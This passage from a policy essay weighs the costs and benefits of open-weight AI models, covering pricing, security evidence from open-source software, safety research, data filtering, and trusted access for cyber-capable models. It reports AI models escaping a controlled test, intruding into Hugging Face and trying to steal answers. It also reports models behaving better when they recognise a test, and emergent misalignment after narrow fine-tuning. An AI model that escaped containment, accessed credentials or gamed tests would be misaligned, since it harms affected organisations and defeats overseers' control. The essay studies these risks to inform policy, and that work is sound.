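Nagle and Yue accept that switching costs, brand loyalty and poor information may explain why customers stay. Customers could save the money they lose through poor information, but not really the money they lose to switching costs, so the split between the two matters a lot. Nagle is also advising chief economist at the Linux Foundation (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which signed the July 2026 letter.

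OpenRouter customers have since moved much of their usage to open-weight models, as he and Yue recommended. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that these models had reached 69.1% of tokens in a later snapshot. If they still cost 87% less per token than closed ones, they would account for only about 22% of spending.

Usage has also grown elsewhere. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by August 2026 Fireworks, a company that hosts open models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. OpenAI's volume has presumably grown since then. They argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Digital Trends' *New open-weight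 AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* reported that some American start-ups had switched to Chinese models to cut costs, while officials were considering action against such models.

Most of these users never download anything, because the full weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes and even a heavily compressed version needs about 1.4. They still benefit when several hosting companies compete on price. Moonshot's licence limits this competition by requiring any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling the model as a service. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

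Some of this use would have spread without open weights. Companies that keep their weights closed also sell small models, and in March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano scored 146.2 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the open DeepSeek-V3.2. Still, the case that open weights sped up the spread of AI is stronger than the case that they advanced the frontier, because the price difference is large and customers have visibly responded to it.

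### Do cheap copies discourage investment?

When customers save money by leaving a closed model, its developer has less to spend on the next one. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi argues that if open models are distilled from closed ones, as some claim, they are largely free-riding on development that closed companies pay for. Those companies might eventually stop funding it.

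Advocates reply that competition makes companies work harder, because a company whose model has a free rival has to build a better one or lose customers. Both effects can be real, and which is stronger depends partly on how long a company's new model stays ahead of the free ones.

Imagine a company with a model that earns $200 million a month. For $1 billion it could build a better one that would earn $300 million a month for nine months, until it became obsolete. With no rivals, the new model would bring in only $100 million a month more than the old one, or $900 million in all, so the company would do better to keep the old model. Now suppose an open model matches the old one and wipes out its earnings. The new model would then bring in the full $300 million a month until an open model matched that too. The company would earn $1.2 billion and make a profit if this took four months, but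 would earn only $900 million and lose money if it took three.

OpenRouter's figures for 2025 showed that real companies don't lose all their customers on the day a rival catches up, which gives them longer to recover their costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also still compete fiercely with each other if every open model disappeared, so open weights may add less pressure than the example suggests.

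Investment so far shows no sign of collapse. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, even though open models stayed only a few months behind, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This counts against the prediction that a short lead makes frontier investment pointless, though less than it might seem to, because much of the spending goes on data centres that can run open models as well as closed ones, and companies might have spent even more without cheap rivals. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year by August 2026.

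Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, predicts that a few closed companies will keep selling the most capable systems at high margins, while open models create more value overall but spread it across many firms. Cloutier and colleagues describe a growing fear that open models will instead become good enough for most work and customers will stop paying extra for the best.

Open-weight developers also have to pay for training, and their finances may be shakier than those of closed developers. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use data from Hugging Face to model why companies release models openly. They estimate that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs, so companies must be counting on later gains. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but by July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion, more than 600 times as much. Moonshot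 priced Kimi K3 close to Anthropic's mid-range models, though it charged a third less for K3.1 Pro. If the later gains don't arrive, these companies could keep their next models closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark, and the supply of cheap models near the frontier would shrink even if no government restricted it.

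## Does openness make AI models safer?

The signatories of the July 2026 letter argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, as people have long argued about software. This is true only if outsiders can inspect the model, some of them do, they find the flaws, and the fixes reach every user. The case for openness also requires open models to be safer than closed models that independent researchers can test.

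### The record of open-source software

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," meaning that if enough people read the code, someone will find each flaw easy to spot. Sceptics replied that making code available doesn't mean anyone will read it.

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared 17 widely used programs, eight open and nine closed. Schryen chose programs that do the same jobs, such as the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer. For each one, he counted the security flaws listed in a US government database from the program's release to January 2009. He also compiled a new record of the repairs. The table shows how often new flaws were published.

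| Type of program | Closed: days between published flaws | Open: days between published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7: 13 | Firefox 2: 5 |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 121 | Thunderbird 1: 14 |
| Web server | Microsoft IIS 5: 41 | Apache 2: 41 |
| Office software | Microsoft Office 2003: 19 | OpenOffice 2: 63 |
| Database | Oracle 10g: 30; DB2 v8: 136 | MySQL 5: 46; PostgreSQL 8: 59 |

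Schryen found no significant difference between open-source and closed-source programs in how flaws became known or how developers repaired them. It also made no difference whether an open-source project accepted code from any volunteer or only from a small team. In an earlier paper on the same programs, Schryen and Rich (2010) concluded that repairs depended on the development community's policy and that the severity of flaws depended on the type of program.

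The counts don't show which programs were safer. A program may have few published flaws because it is well made or because nobody has checked it, and Schryen warns against using the figures as a ranking. Firefox's frequent flaws could even mean that more people were testing it. Schryen also cites a study of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, in which half the flaws in the original code survived for at least 2.6 years, so people were evidently not finding all of them quickly.

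The security researcher Ross Anderson showed that, in theory, open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions, because anything that makes flaws easier to find helps attackers as much as testers. Under real conditions, either kind of system can be more secure.

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied 400 million security alerts from 960 client organisations to compare attempts to exploit open-source and closed software. LinuxInsider reported that attackers were more likely to exploit flaws in open-source software, and that these attacks spread sooner, reached more targets and were more numerous. One plausible reason is that attackers can study the code to learn how a flaw works. They may also learn from the corrected code, which open projects often publish before most users have installed it.

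On a mailing list for security specialists, dave (2010) replied in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* that such conclusions needed much more analysis and that better analysis would probably contradict them. One possible problem is that an alarm system counts only the attacks it recognises. If open code makes good detection rules easier to write, attacks on open-source software will set off more alarms even if they are no more common.

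Both studies are old and neither settles the question, but they provide little evidence that publishing code alone makes software safer.

### Heartbleed and xz

Two famous cases show how much the security of open-source software depends on who happens to examine the code. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. To check that a connection was still working, one computer could send another a short message and a number giving the message's length, and the other computer would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the number was correct, so an attacker could send one character, give its length as 64,000, and receive whatever was stored next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

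The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's code, which anyone could read, for about two years, from March 2012 to April 2014, before an engineer at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. OpenSSL had very few paid developers, and many of the companies that relied on it seem to have assumed that somebody else was checking the code. The fix was a simple check that a message's stated length matched its real length, but each website had to install it.

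In the second case, the flaw was deliberate. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz, a compression program in most versions of Linux. In early 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers. Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and included the instructions that activated it in the packaged release but left them out of the public code repository.

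Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings in March 2024, before the backdoor reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems. Because xz was open, he could investigate it without asking permission. But public review had missed the backdoor, and he found it only because the delay made him curious. As with the fake PyTorch package of 2022, reading the public source code would not have revealed the whole attack.

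### What safety researchers do with weights

Outsiders who have a model's weights can study it in ways that a chat window doesn't allow, and many do. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a review by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights. Researchers who used closed models almost always just prompted them, which means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs.

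Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. Each layer turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can record these for two kinds of input, such as true and false statements, and look for a pattern that distinguishes them. The researcher can then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the pattern may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

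Open weights also let researchers compare many models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights. It finds that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, grows predictably with size. This is a problem for safety testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in real use.

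Another line of research began when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples in which an assistant answers requests with code that contains security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also behaved in toxic and otherwise harmful ways on general prompts unrelated to code. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

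Betley's team also ran controls to find the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The models seem to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant gives someone dangerous code without saying so. A company that fine-tunes a model for one narrow job could therefore damage its behaviour elsewhere, and tests limited to that job would miss the damage.

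GPT-4o's weights are not public, so the team must have fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. The basic discovery didn't require open weights. But other researchers could look inside the open model for an explanation, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that the narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training.

A closed company could make a lot of this research possible through structured access, which means letting outsiders do specified kinds of work on a model without giving them the weights:

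| Research | What it needs | Could a closed company allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for harmful answers | Prompting | Yes, through its ordinary service |
| Studying how fine-tuning changes behaviour | A way to train the model further | Yes, if it accepts the training data and method |
| Reading or changing activations | Access to the model's internals | Yes, under supervision, but ordinary services don't offer it |
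| Repeating an old experiment exactly | The same version of the model | Only while it keeps that version running |
| Testing what happens without certain training data | Code, data and computing power to train a new model | Weights alone wouldn't help |

The main advantage of having a model's weights is that researchers can work independently of the company that built it. They don't need its approval for an experiment that might embarrass it, and nobody can withdraw the model halfway through. Tse, Galeev and colleagues add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that testers can use the same tools as real attackers, which makes their tests more realistic. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from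 legal action, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

Safety research doesn't always need the strongest models. The largest model in the evaluation-awareness study had 70 billion weights, compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion, and emergent misalignment showed up clearly in a model with 32 billion. Some problems may appear only in more capable models, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research close to the frontier. Still, researchers could get much of the benefit from models that are too weak to be very dangerous.

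None of these studies compared the number of faults found by testers who had a model's weights with the number found by testers who had supervised access to the same model. So it's hard to say how much safety research would lose if companies offered good structured access, which few now do, instead of weights.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A programmer can read OpenSSL's code and see that a check is missing, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. The creator of the xz backdoor hid code in test files, which reviewers had little reason to inspect. A file of weights is even harder to inspect because it consists of billions of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers can identify some patterns in them, but most testing still involves trying inputs and watching what the model does, which can easily miss a backdoor.

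People may find a fault in a model without knowing how to fix it. Developers fixed Heartbleed by adding one check to the code, but emergent misalignment has no faulty line to correct. A developer who trains the model further to suppress the bad answers may leave the cause in place or damage something else.

Once a developer fixes a fault in a model, the fix has to reach the people using it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to an earlier version on its own servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn those copies. The GPT-4o case also shows that outsiders can find a serious fault in a closed model without its weights, and that the company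 can then correct it for everyone.

A flaw in a popular open model can also spread to thousands of products, because developers fine-tune the model and others build on the result. Tse and colleagues point out that a repair helps only if all these developers choose to adopt it. They also warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model might make it less safe without realising it.

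CAISI notes that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, however well the original model resists manipulative prompts. People who remove them on purpose have no reason to install a fix.

An open model might well do better than a closed one on accidental faults, because more people can look for their causes. When the problem is deliberate misuse, outside scrutiny mostly helps developers learn how to build the next model, which can be open or closed. Research on open weights can therefore make AI safer in general even if releasing a particular model makes that model more dangerous. Advocates of openness tend to focus on the general benefit, while critics focus on the danger of the particular release.

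### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

If developers can't repair an open model after release, they need safeguards that last. Most safeguards come late in development, when a developer trains a finished model to refuse certain requests or tries to make it "unlearn" a subject. Casper and colleagues report that even the best of these methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests. The late training apparently suppresses the knowledge without removing it.

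In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to stop models from learning about potentially dangerous biology at all. They removed text on the subject from the training data and then trained models from scratch.

The team used two filters on the training documents. The first was fast and flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents passed it and needed no further review. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Running both filters took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. For most of the training, however, the team skipped the second filter and deleted everything the first had flagged, about one in twelve of all documents.

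Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team tested them on a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, which experts consider a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this set, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

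The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best late safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly made the late safeguards ineffective, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

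This is probably the most encouraging result so far for people who want open models to be safe, but the team is careful about how far it goes:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. One type of late safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences survived every attack the team tried.
- The models were small and fairly weak, and the team tested factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a long project.
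- Someone who can afford a little hostile training can usually afford more. The team thinks good data would be harder to get than computing power, but they haven't tested this. The biology questions and documents they used belong to a larger collection, which also covers cybersecurity and chemistry and reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but not to be rude. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, so results depend on how the filtering is done. They also question how well filtering can work for computer security, where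 attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

The team also trained models on deliberately false biology. This didn't help much, and it often made filtered models better at the test questions, perhaps because it taught them to recognise the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* relied on an open architecture, public training data and public tests, but the team trained its own models instead of using anyone's released weights. The paper is therefore better evidence for open research than for open weights. The team published its models for others to study but withheld the text it had filtered out.

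### A part that developers can remove

Filtering removes knowledge that some people, such as virologists working on vaccines, legitimately need. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but each extra version requires another expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the company AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic.

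GRAM adds a few small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. For a layer with input h, the output is

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

E₁ is the main module, which is always on. E₂ might be the module for virology and E₃ the one for cybersecurity. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main module and the virology module predict the text together. Training then always adjusts the virology module, but adjusts the rest of the model only some of the time, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in that module. Deleting the module removes most of that knowledge.

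To measure how much a model knows about a subject, the team compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means that it predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model does at the end of training. A score of 0.6 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through. The first experiment used children's stories on 48 topics, with a tiny model of 26 million weights and removable modules for four of the topics:

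| | Five models, each trained on filtered data | One GRAM model, switched between five settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics the model should keep | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Example of a removed topic (stories about deadlines) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Training runs | 5 | 1 |

A story about a deadline is mostly ordinary English, so a model can predict much of it without having read any others. A score as high as 0.61 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the topic is still there.

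The team then trained models with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again came close to filtering. In a more realistic test, where half the training text had no subject label, GRAM did much better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects against 0.85 (lower is better). A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. With GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of that knowledge even without a label.

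Larger models, up to 5 billion weights, fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues caution, however, that the larger models still knew more about those subjects than smaller ones did.

A developer could delete the sensitive modules before releasing a model openly, and still let a vetted laboratory use the complete model through a service. Anthropic cited this work in July as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

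Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models, and nobody knows whether the separation survives post-training. GRAM's test was also much easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore a removed subject with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien's team used. Roland's team expects that a more determined effort would recover some of the knowledge, as it would with filtering. Neither method can cleanly separate two abilities that rely on the same knowledge.

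### What open-weight developers do now

Developers have been slow to adopt these safeguards, or at least to report them. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages for safety, or tracing copies afterwards. Developers may have used safeguards they didn't report, but outsiders can't check those.

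A later review for the research organisation RAND had similar results. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most evaluation practices assume a closed model and miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed practices designed for open models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. By their count, one family met all four criteria and most met none. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not fully independent, but the second covers far more models.

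The non-profit SaferAI tested a single model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that have both harmful and legitimate uses.

A refusal would not stop a skilled attacker who has the weights, so the lack of refusals matters less in that case than it would with a closed model. It matters more when someone with little skill types a request. The lack of refusals also suggests that Z.ai hadn't taken even the easiest precautions in these areas, although some of the biology tasks could have come from a legitimate researcher, and refusing them all would hinder such research.

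Testing open models well is also technically hard. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems. Evaluators can't try every way of modifying a model, and a safeguard that withstands one method may fail against another. Developers want to mark their models so they can recognise modified copies, but ordinary changes such as compression can erase the marks. With current methods, tracing which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of comparisons. Developers could also keep part of a model on their own servers during a trial period, but this slows the model, and nobody knows how easily users could reconstruct the missing part.

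Researchers are starting to build common tests. TamperBench, made by a team led by Saad Hossain at the University of Waterloo, measures how well models keep their safeguards after modification. In the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain says that defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once other people can change it.

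Companies have little commercial reason to fix this, because filtering costs money and may remove abilities that customers want, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Z.ai has nevertheless become more cautious. The risk framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, calls for stricter limits before an open release than before a closed one, because the developer can't add controls afterwards. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is enough time to find some faults, but probably not enough to retrain a large model without the knowledge that makes it dangerous.

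## In cybersecurity, do restrictions slow defenders more than attackers?

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to work on its safeguards. A delay can also help defenders if they can use the model before attackers do. Many advocates of openness instead expect limits on release to hurt defenders, because criminals and spies ignore terms of use and find another way to get what they want, while a hospital's security team follows the rules and goes without. The signatories of the July 2026 letter made a version of this argument.

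The argument is probably strongest in cybersecurity, because software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to millions of computers. There is also a lot of recent evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 giving models with strong hacking skills only to selected defenders.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research that people could misuse helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote soon after OpenAI held back GPT-2. Many of OpenAI's critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker first and publishes it later. Two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of GPT-2 to show that attackers could easily build one.

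Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that attackers of middling ability gain most, because they can use a technique they could not have invented. A spy agency with excellent researchers may discover the technique itself, and a petty criminal may not understand the paper. Who benefits also depends on what is published. A new idea mostly helps skilled people, working code helps the less skilled, and model weights help those who couldn't have paid for the training.

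The same two conditions apply to defenders, who also need a fix. Publication helps them more if it leads many people to look for a fix, if a good one exists, and if that fix can reach everyone at risk cheaply. Software flaws usually meet all three of these conditions. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a harder case, a weakness in master-key systems for buildings that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, so landlords around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand.

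Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse would be like flaws in physical locks, which can't be fixed with a software update. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no update can stop people trusting a familiar voice. They argued, tentatively, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so a release that makes misuse worse might still be worthwhile.

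A model that searches for software flaws partly resembles both cases. Each flaw it finds may be easy to patch, and its searches would help the software's maintainer as much as an attacker. But releasing the model, unlike publishing one flaw, lets anyone find many flaws at once, in programs whose maintainers may not have started looking. The maintainers have to fix every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one.

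### How a head start can backfire

An example with invented numbers shows what a restriction can gain and lose. Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding flaws. With it, a group of vetted defenders needs two months to find and patch the flaws in their systems, and everyone else needs four. Attackers can use the model as soon as they get it. The company can release it openly in month 0, or give it to the vetted defenders in month 0 and to the public in month 6.

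| | Vetted defenders are exposed for | Others are exposed for | Others, if they also receive the vetted defenders' fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release in month 0 | 2 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| Restriction, and attackers wait until month 6 | 0 months | 4 months | 0 months |
| Restriction, but attackers get access in month 1 | 1 month | 9 months | 2 months |

In the first two columns of numbers, each group has to protect itself. If the restriction works, the vetted defenders finish patching four months before the attackers get the model. The other defenders gain nothing, because they still get the model on the same day as the attackers, and their four months of exposure just come later. If attackers steal the model or build an equivalent by month 1, the other defenders are exposed for nine months, because they can't start patching until month 6 and don't finish until month 10.

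Whether this gamble is worthwhile depends on the chance of a leak and on who is in the vetted group. If the two groups are equally important, average exposure is three months with open release, two with a restriction that works and five with one that leaks. The restriction is better on average only if the chance of a leak is below one in three. But if the vetted group runs 80% of the systems that matter, the averages become 2.4, 0.8 and 2.6 months, and the restriction is better on average if the chance of a leak is below 89%.

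Most organisations patch their browsers and operating systems by installing the maker's update. The last column assumes that the vetted defenders are the makers, and that everyone else has installed the makers' fixes by month 3. Under these assumptions, the restriction is better for both groups even if attackers get access in month 1.

That column is too optimistic for a factory with custom software or a hospital with old equipment that no maker supports. A fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it. And if attackers had an equally good model from the start, the restriction would protect nobody. If the others had to do their own patching, they would be exposed for ten months, compared with four under open release. Advocates of openness often seem to be thinking of this last case.

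### The safeguards that blocked an investigation

The best evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders comes from an autonomous AI agent's intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring had flagged the intrusion, but staff still had to work out what the intruder had touched from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands from the log, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. With AI, they did in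 hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

Having GLM-5.2's weights let Hugging Face use the model without sending the credentials to a commercial host. It was also useful that the model rarely refused to help, though such a host might have offered it without strict safeguards too. SaferAI criticised this lack of refusals.

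Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

The company didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. It pointed out that the attacker had followed no usage policy, while the safeguards had stopped its own staff. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). According to Fortune (2026), they had escaped from a controlled test and were trying to steal the answers.

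No criminal had downloaded a model or talked a hosted one out of its safeguards, so the incident isn't evidence of which kind criminals prefer. It does show that closed weights don't guarantee containment, since a company can lose control of a model that nobody outside it has ever had. A Chinese open model helped an American company investigate the attack, which American closed models had carried out, in the same month that US officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese models.

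Hugging Face's investigation clearly benefited from a capable open model that no supplier could block. But the case is weak evidence for releasing the newest models immediately, because GLM-5.2 was already several months behind the frontier. A policy that delayed only the strongest models would have left Hugging Face just as well off.

Closed companies could also solve part of the problem by approving investigators in advance. Anthropic now lets approved security teams use its models to investigate incidents and analyse malware, and aims to answer applications within a few days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). That is too slow for a company that applies in the middle of an attack. The programme also generally requires Anthropic to retain data to watch for misuse, though Anthropic has made some exceptions and plans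 to let eligible companies store the data on infrastructure they control.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, and for the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study it (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

### Who gets trusted access?

Trusted access means giving vetted users a capability that is withheld from the public. The largest example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free use of the model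 and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

By then, Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including health care and energy companies, provided they met its security requirements. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards (Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026)). The purpose was to give defenders a window of time before that happened (Anthropic's *Bringing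 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). Open models have since come within 4 to 7 months of the frontier in hacking, so the window may be closer to 6 months than 12.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for specialised work. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that neither this model nor Mythos Preview was available to the public, because adequate safeguards against large-scale misuse did not yet exist.

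Anthropic widened access again in October, when it merged Glasswing with a second programme for security professionals. The new version has three levels. Anthropic tested the limits by running Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, five times each:

| Level | Who can use it | What it allows | Result of 50 attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | Anyone | Reviewing code and finding flaws in one's own source code | Safeguards stopped all 50 at the first prompt |
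| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws | Safeguards stepped in 46 times, and 4 attacks succeeded |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | No blocks, and 34 attacks succeeded |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations, vetted together with the US government | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight control | – |

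The results suggest that the levels differ and that a user with Red Team Access gets the model's full ability at this task. They don't show how often the safeguards hinder honest work. To measure that, Anthropic would need to count the legitimate requests they refuse. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the public models block most cybersecurity work and that the company is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding.

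The biggest software makers got Mythos in April or earlier, while regional hospitals, town utilities and independent researchers had to wait until October to apply for the new Defense Access. Starting with the makers made sense because their fixes reach so many other people, but organisations that depend on unusual or neglected software benefited much less from the head start.

Some critics doubt that withholding Mythos gave defenders much of a head start. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check. If he is right, attackers could already find flaws just as well with public models, and withholding Mythos mostly brought Anthropic good publicity.

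The evidence in Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) is against him, though not conclusive. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions differ, and Mozilla's staff may have searched harder the second time, but an increase this large is hard to explain by effort alone.

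### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A head start is useful only if defenders repair their systems before it runs out. Several counts of Glasswing's results exist, and they measure different things:

| What people counted | Flaws found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Flaws found by Glasswing partners from April to July, plus Anthropic's own open-source findings to October | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 |
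| Anthropic's public record of open-source findings on 2 November | 37,966, many of them unchecked | 217 |
| Open-source flaws in Anthropic's disclosure programme in late November | 5,087 | 629 |

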